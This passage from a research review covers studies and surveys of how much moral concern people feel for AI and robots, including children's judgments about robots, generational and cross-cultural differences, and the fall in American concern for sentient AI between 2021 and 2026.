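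People who avoided some or all animal products were not clearly more likely to agree that fairness applies to AIs. They gave more of a $2 bonus to charity, but the most popular charities were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that concern may spread between animals and AIs, because people who donated more also showed more concern for AI on some measures. Those correlations were only .12 to .15, so any spread is small.

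Children's concern for pets may also carry over to robots. *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (Ayalon, Hok and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Chernyak and Gary introduced children aged 5 and 7 to a robot dog. When the robot seemed to move on its own, children who had a real dog at home were more likely than other children to treat the robot kindly. This carry-over may be limited to machines that resemble an animal the child already knows.

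A person can have a wide moral circle that excludes machines, or a narrow one that includes them. Suppose Grace rescues hens and sends money to refugees because she wants to reduce suffering wherever it occurs. If she believes that a chatbot feels no more than a calculator does, her principles give her no reason to worry about it. Ravi grew up reading novels about androids and would sign a petition for robot rights, but he rarely thinks about foreigners or farm animals. Grace would care about AI if she came to believe it could suffer, whereas Ravi's concern may come from his fondness for android characters.

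### Younger and older adults

In an analysis they had not planned, Pauketat and Anthis compared four generations of participants. The fairness column shows average agreement that fairness applies to AIs.

| Generation | People | Fairness (1 to 7) | Support for AI rights policies (1 to 5) | Size of moral circle (0 to 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z (18 to 25) | 81 | 3.15 | 2.68 | 17.65 |
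| Millennials (26 to 41) | 131 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 17.08 |
| Generation X (42 to 57) | 49 | 2.48 | 2.20 | 17.90 |
| Boomers (58 to 76) | 22 | 2.32 | 1.81 | 15.86 |

The two younger generations showed more concern for AI than the two older ones, but the size of people's moral circles did not clearly differ between generations. This is another sign that concern for AI is partly separate from concern in general. The survey included only 22 boomers, so the figures for the oldest group are rough. A single survey can't show whether people care less about machines as they age or whether people born earlier have always cared less.

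### How children judge harm to robots

Sommer and colleagues (2019) studied how much moral concern children aged 4 to 10 have for robots compared with living things and objects. According to Ayalon and colleagues, the children watched someone "harm" different entities by putting a box over them. The children thought robots deserved less moral treatment than living things but more than non-living ones. Older children accepted harm to objects and animal-like robots more readily than younger children did, but both groups had similar views on humanoid robots.

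Later research suggests that concern for humanoid robots also falls with age. Reinecke and colleagues, whose first experiment is described earlier, asked 148 children aged 5 to 10 whether it was okay to push or insult a boy, a robot and a toy bear. Children thought mistreating the robot was slightly more acceptable than mistreating the boy, by about 0.3 points on what appears to be a 0-to-3 scale. The difference between the bear and the boy was about 1.1 points. The gap between the robot and the boy was wider among older children.

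Older children also thought the robot was less able to feel hunger and fear, and children who saw less feeling in a character were more accepting of harm to it. Judgments about the character's self-control and ability to tell right from wrong mattered too, but about half as much.

In another experiment by the same team, 151 children received four tokens that they could exchange for a prize or give away. They gave the robot about as many as they gave the boy or the bear, though older children were less generous to the robot. Some children gave tokens to a rock. An experimenter was watching, so some children may have been trying to look generous.

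Most of these robots had a human shape, but Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) also asked about household devices in *The minds of machines*. They showed 127 American children, aged 4 to 11, short videos of a Roomba, an Alexa speaker and the small humanoid robot Nao, and asked how wrong it would be to hit or yell at each one.

| Device | Wrongness of hitting or yelling (0 to 3) | Ability to think and know good from bad (0 to 3) |
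|---|---|---|
| Nao | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| Alexa | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Roomba | 1.84 | 0.66 |

Children thought that the Roomba had less of a mind than the other two but objected almost equally to mistreating all three. Perhaps they were partly applying a general rule against hitting and yelling, or thinking about breaking their parents' things. Their ratings of how wrong the mistreatment was fell by 0.14 points per year of age, or about one point between ages 4 and 11.

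Moral concern for robots seems to keep declining into the teenage years. In *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen found that 8- and 9-year-olds were more likely than 14- and 15-year-olds to see hitting a robot as morally wrong.

Children also distinguish between harming a robot and treating it unfairly. Ayalon and colleagues told 273 children aged 4 to 9 about someone who gave one child an extra reward instead of throwing it away, which left another child or a robot with less. Participants thought this was fairer when a robot got less than when a child did. In the second of two experiments, they also thought a child would be more upset than a robot, and older participants distinguished more sharply between the two.

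Even very young children may consider a robot's behavior when judging whether to save it. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, gave preschoolers in China dilemmas about a vehicle heading toward people or robots. Children thought it was more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot, but didn't distinguish between the two when both had behaved well. Each dilemma pitted humans against other humans or robots against other robots, so the results don't show whom children would save if they had to choose between a human and a robot.

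Children may show less moral concern for machines as they grow up because they learn how machines work. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, older children were much more likely to say that a device had to follow its programming. But children also come to draw a sharper line between humans and animals, so learning about technology is probably not the whole explanation.

### Is Japan more accepting of robots?

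Official recognition of robots and chatbots may reflect a wish for publicity more than the public's moral concern. Some well-known cases seem to fit the popular view that Japanese people accept robots more readily because Shinto, unlike Christianity, allows that objects can have spirits. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) mentions that Paro, a robot seal used in care homes, received an entry in a Japanese household registry in 2010, and that Tokyo granted residence to a chatbot in 2017. But Saudi Arabia, which has no animist tradition to explain the decision, gave citizenship to the robot Sophia that same year.

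Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in the United States and Japan for *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*. They found that moral attitudes toward robots are related in different ways in the two countries to two values that people often associate with religion, animism and anthropocentrism (putting humans at the center of moral concern). An earlier preprint by the same team, *Religiosity differently influences moral attitude for robots in the US and Japan*, reported a similar result for religiosity.

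The popular explanation is too simple, because the same belief doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Becoming more religious may strengthen an American's belief that only humans have souls, but it may make it easier for a Japanese person to see a spirit in a robot. This difference is in how belief relates to concern within each country, so it doesn't by itself show which country has more moral concern for machines on average.

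People outside Japan also hold animist beliefs. Techno-animism was one of the best predictors of moral concern among Pauketat and Anthis's American participants, although the questions measuring it were rather abstract. One was whether the boundaries between humanity, nature and technology are "vague and interchangeable", and someone might agree with that without believing in spirits.

Japan and the United States look alike on some questions. Martínez and Winter cite surveys in which only a minority in each country favored legal rights for robots. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* that Japanese and American participants blamed robots in similar ways for their choices in moral dilemmas. But blame concerns robots as moral agents, so people in the two countries could still differ in how much they want to protect robots.

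Japan may be more accepting of robots in some ways, such as willingness to have one in the home. But a family can welcome a robot because it is useful, without thinking that anyone could wrong it.

### Familiarity and use

People who have more contact with AI tend to show more concern for it. In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, people with more frequent contact were more likely to agree that fairness applies to AIs and tended to attribute more mind to future AIs (.19 for both). But the survey's measure of contact combined using AI with reading about it or watching it in films, so the link could come from media exposure rather than use.

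Harris and Anthis reviewed 294 publications and also report that people with experience of robots are more willing to grant them moral consideration, though only a few of the publications were psychological studies. In an experiment by Spence and colleagues, 167 students watched a recorded appeal to support a robot rights petition, which a person made in one version and a robot made in the other. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 46% said they would sign, and students with more experience of robots were more likely to say so. It made no difference whether a human or a robot asked.

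Experience doesn't seem to have the same effect on children. Flanagan and colleagues found no significant link between children's judgments of the three devices and their exposure to technology, as reported by their parents. But 87% of the children had some exposure, so the researchers had few inexperienced children to compare them with.

None of these links shows that using AI makes people care about it. People who already think of machines as possible friends are more likely to download a companion chatbot. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to assign people at random to use AI or not.

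Some experiments have tested the effects of information or imagination instead of real use. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* describes an experiment in which Lima and colleagues randomly assigned people to read different corrections of common misconceptions about AI rights. The corrections increased support for those rights, especially when they gave examples of nonhumans that already have legal rights. Tanibe and colleagues found that imagining helping a robot led people to see more of a mind in it. Both results suggest that attitudes toward machines can shift quickly, though imagining helping a robot once is very different from talking to a chatbot every day for a year.

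To test whether using a companion chatbot changes people's moral concern for AI, researchers could recruit people who have never used one, give half of them a chatbot for several months and give the others an equally entertaining game. They would ask both groups about their concern for AI before and after. Concern might increase as users became attached to the chatbot, or decrease as they noticed it forgetting their names and repeating itself. Asking about chatbots in general would also help, since people can become fond of their own chatbot without caring about anyone else's.

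## Has concern for AI grown or shrunk since 2021?

Americans' moral concern for sentient AI has shrunk since 2021. In the AIMS survey, agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in 2026, and agreement that they deserve to be in the moral circle fell from 48% to 37%. Some measures did not decline, and concern for some kinds of machine rose between 2021 and 2023. Researchers have suggested several explanations, such as fear of AI, but nobody has shown which is right.

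### How the survey tracks opinion

The Sentience Institute repeats its survey with a new sample of American adults each time. Its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare Since 2021* (2026) lists five main waves that share 86 questions.

| Wave | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November to December | 1,232 |
| 2023 | April to June | 1,169 |
| 2024 | November to December | 1,099 |
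| 2025 | November | 1,151 |
| 2026 | November | 1,344 |

The researchers weight the answers to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for one wave, so it is about 4 for the difference between two waves. Each wave has different respondents, so the survey can show that overall opinion changed but not which people changed their minds.

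Two AIMS surveys each had 1,099 respondents. One was a mid-2023 supplement on AI safety, which Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) describe in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. The other was the main 2024 wave, whose size Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) confirm in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*.

In 2023, 61.5% of people in the main wave supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 69.5% in the supplement. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) highlights the higher figure, which is almost the same as the 2026 result, so a reader who mistook the supplement for a main wave could wrongly conclude that opinion had not changed. The supplement asked mainly about the risks and regulation of AI, which may have made people more cautious by the time they reached the question. The eight-point difference between the two surveys, conducted within a few months of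 each other, is as large as the fall in support for welfare standards over five years.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026

The table combines the Sentience Institute's figures with those in its earlier reports and in Gault (2026), *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Opinion | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
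| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 71% | – | 64% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be in the moral circle | 48% | – | – | 37% |
| Supports welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | – | – | 51% |
| Supports legal rights for sentient AIs | – | 38% | – | 31% |
| Some AI is already sentient | 18% | – | 17% | 17% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Sentient AIs will harm humans | 69% | – | – | 82% |
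| AI should be subservient to humans | most | – | – | 85% |

The table has no column for 2025 because Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) mentions that year's wave without giving results for individual questions.

All four measures of moral concern fell by more than chance would explain. Agreement about respect fell by about four points in the year and a half that included ChatGPT's release, and by another seven in the three and a half years that followed. The decline was two to three points a year in both periods, so ChatGPT's release doesn't stand out as a turning point.

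Support for a ban on sentient AI doesn't necessarily show low concern for it, since some people may want the ban to protect humans and others to protect the AI. In the first wave, caution about developing sentient AI was unrelated to moral consideration for it, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. People can also want AI to be subservient and still have some concern for it. The 2026 figures for respect and subservience add up to far more than 100%, so many people must have agreed with both.

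The survey's way of counting agreement leaves some doubt about how many people became less concerned. The percentages include everyone who at least "somewhat" agrees, but leave out those who choose "No opinion". Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 agree that sentient AIs deserve respect, 20 disagree and 20 have no opinion. The survey would report 75% agreement (60 out of 80). If 14 of the undecided people later disagreed, it would report 64% (60 out of 94), even though nobody who used to agree had changed their mind. Many people probably had no firm view of sentient AI in 2021, so some of the decline could have happened this way. Reporting the share with no opinion in each wave would show how much of it did.

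### The rise before the fall

Some kinds of concern rose between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 results from the survey's second wave with those from 2021. After correction for the number of comparisons, only nine had clearly changed. People saw more mind in existing AIs, especially an ability to think analytically, and showed more concern for animal-like companion robots. They also felt more threatened by AI.

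Concern for other machines, such as language algorithms, rose slightly, while agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell slightly. Neither change was clear on its own at the time.

This mixture makes the results easy to misread. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that moral concern had increased significantly by 2023, and gives as an example the 71% who agreed that sentient AI deserves respect. That figure is high, but lower than in 2021. Both results can be true because the survey measures concern in different ways. Someone might feel warmer toward robot dogs after seeing a charming one, while becoming less sure that a sentient machine should have rights.

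The Sentience Institute reports that more people also saw emotions and feelings in AI in 2023, but that these perceptions had returned to their 2021 level by 2026. The perceptions therefore can't explain why agreement about respect was 11 points lower in 2026 than in 2021. People answering the question about respect are also told to assume that the AI is sentient, so doubts about present machines should affect their answers less.

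In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the questionnaire to a second sample of 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where many psychologists recruit participants. Their average moral concern for the survey's 11 kinds of machine was 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.94 in the main sample. Fewer of them supported banning sentient AI (57%, compared with 66%). Differences in characteristics such as age, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. A researcher who compared a national sample from 2021 with a Prolific sample from 2026 could therefore find a decline even if nobody's opinion had changed.

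### Are people less concerned because they feel threatened?

Fear of AI rose as moral concern for it fell, which fits the historical pattern of people caring less about groups they see as dangerous. Pauketat and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fear and moral concern might trade off against each other. The perceived threat can also be non-physical. In a May 2026 poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 64% of American adults agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

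But the evidence from individuals shows a weaker link between feeling threatened by AI and concern for it than the trend suggests. In Pauketat and Anthis's separate 2021 survey, feeling threatened made little difference to people's concern. In 2024, the Prolific participants felt less threatened than the main sample but also showed less concern. In the experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, describing an AI as autonomous increased both threat and concern, so an increase in one doesn't necessarily reduce the other.

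In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis come closer to studying the trend. They analyzed the 2021 and 2023 survey waves, with year and perceived threat among their predictors. However, the outcome they predicted was how people expect humans to treat sentient AI, not how people think it deserves to be treated. Someone who expects widespread cruelty to machines may still think it wrong.

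A better test would randomly assign people to read about AI systems breaking into computer networks, AI systems helping to find new drugs, or something unrelated to AI. If threat reduces concern for AI, people who read about the break-ins should show the least concern. This experiment could show that threat can lower concern, but not that it caused the whole decline since 2021.

### Distance, daily use and the end of science fiction

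Americans also feel less socially connected to AI than they used to, according to the Sentience Institute. Respondents choose pictures to show how connected they think humans are to each kind of machine. In the 2021 wave, machines that respondents saw as more connected to humans tended to receive more moral concern. The weaker connection may have reduced concern, or people may feel less connected to machines because they care less about them.

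Other people's opinions may also make people feel more distant from AI. Gault reports that almost 70% of respondents in 2026 agreed that most people who are important to them think robots and AIs cannot have feelings. Someone surrounded by such people might hesitate to defend a chatbot, even if they privately doubted that view.

Daily use could have a similar effect if it makes AI seem like an ordinary tool. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Someone who has a chatbot rewrite their emails every morning may come to see it the way they see a spreadsheet. One AIMS respondent described AI systems as "non-living tools".

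The timing fits this explanation, but comparisons between people don't support it. In 2021, owning a robot or AI device did not predict moral consideration for AI. In 2024, people who read or watched more about AI showed more concern for it. Gault's article therefore goes beyond the survey when it claims that people dislike AI more the more they interact with it. The comparisons don't rule out an effect of daily use, though, because people choose whether to use AI, and reading about robots is quite different from using a chatbot at work.

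The remaining explanation is that a once hypothetical question now seems real. A respondent asked about respect in 2021 might have pictured a lovable film robot, but by 2026 might think of the customer service bot that refused them a refund. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers, told Gault that opinions are changing because AI is "no longer just science fiction for people". Janet Pauketat, who led the project, thinks people are reacting as if sentient AIs "were already here".

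The share of respondents who believe sentient AI already exists has stayed low, at about 17 or 18%, but others may think it is close. Among people who thought AI could become sentient, the median estimate of how long that would take fell from 10 years in 2021 to 5 in 2023, though this change was not statistically significant. Granting legal rights to machines could be expensive for someone who expects to own one in five years, which is not a concern when the machines are fictional.

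This seems a plausible reason for at least part of the decline, but researchers can't test it with the AIMS trends because the survey has no question about what people are picturing. They could test it by asking half of a new sample about sentient AIs in 2030 and the other half about those in 2130. If the explanation is right, the answers about 2130 should look more like those from 2021.

Americans may also have become less concerned about nonhumans in general. The survey's questions about whether animals and the environment deserve to be in the moral circle offer a way to check. In 2021 and 2023, both scored well above sentient AIs. If their scores have held steady since then, the decline is probably specific to AI, but if they have fallen by a similar amount, explanations based on chatbots would look much weaker.

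An average could also hide people moving in opposite directions. Anthis expects a growing divide between people who care for AI and people who flatly oppose it, and points to those who already have AI friends or romantic partners. If the divide were growing, both "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers should become more common in later waves.

### Other polls repeated over time

Other pollsters have tracked attitudes to AI, but they mostly ask how AI will affect people rather than what people owe to AI. Their results are less negative than the AIMS figures on threat. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a global poll in which the share of people who said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, although anxiety rose too. In the United States, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that people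 saw both risks and benefits, much as they had in the university's 2022 report. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated its main questions after only about four months, too soon to reveal a trend like the one in AIMS.

These results can't confirm or contradict the fall in moral concern, and no one seems to have repeatedly surveyed people outside the United States on whether AI deserves such concern. The surveys on robot rights in countries such as Japan and China, mentioned earlier, were each done only once. The decline could therefore be peculiar to Americans or part of a worldwide change. Repeating the AIMS questions in countries where people are growing more optimistic about AI would also help test whether fear of AI explains the decline. If concern fell there too, that explanation would be less convincing.
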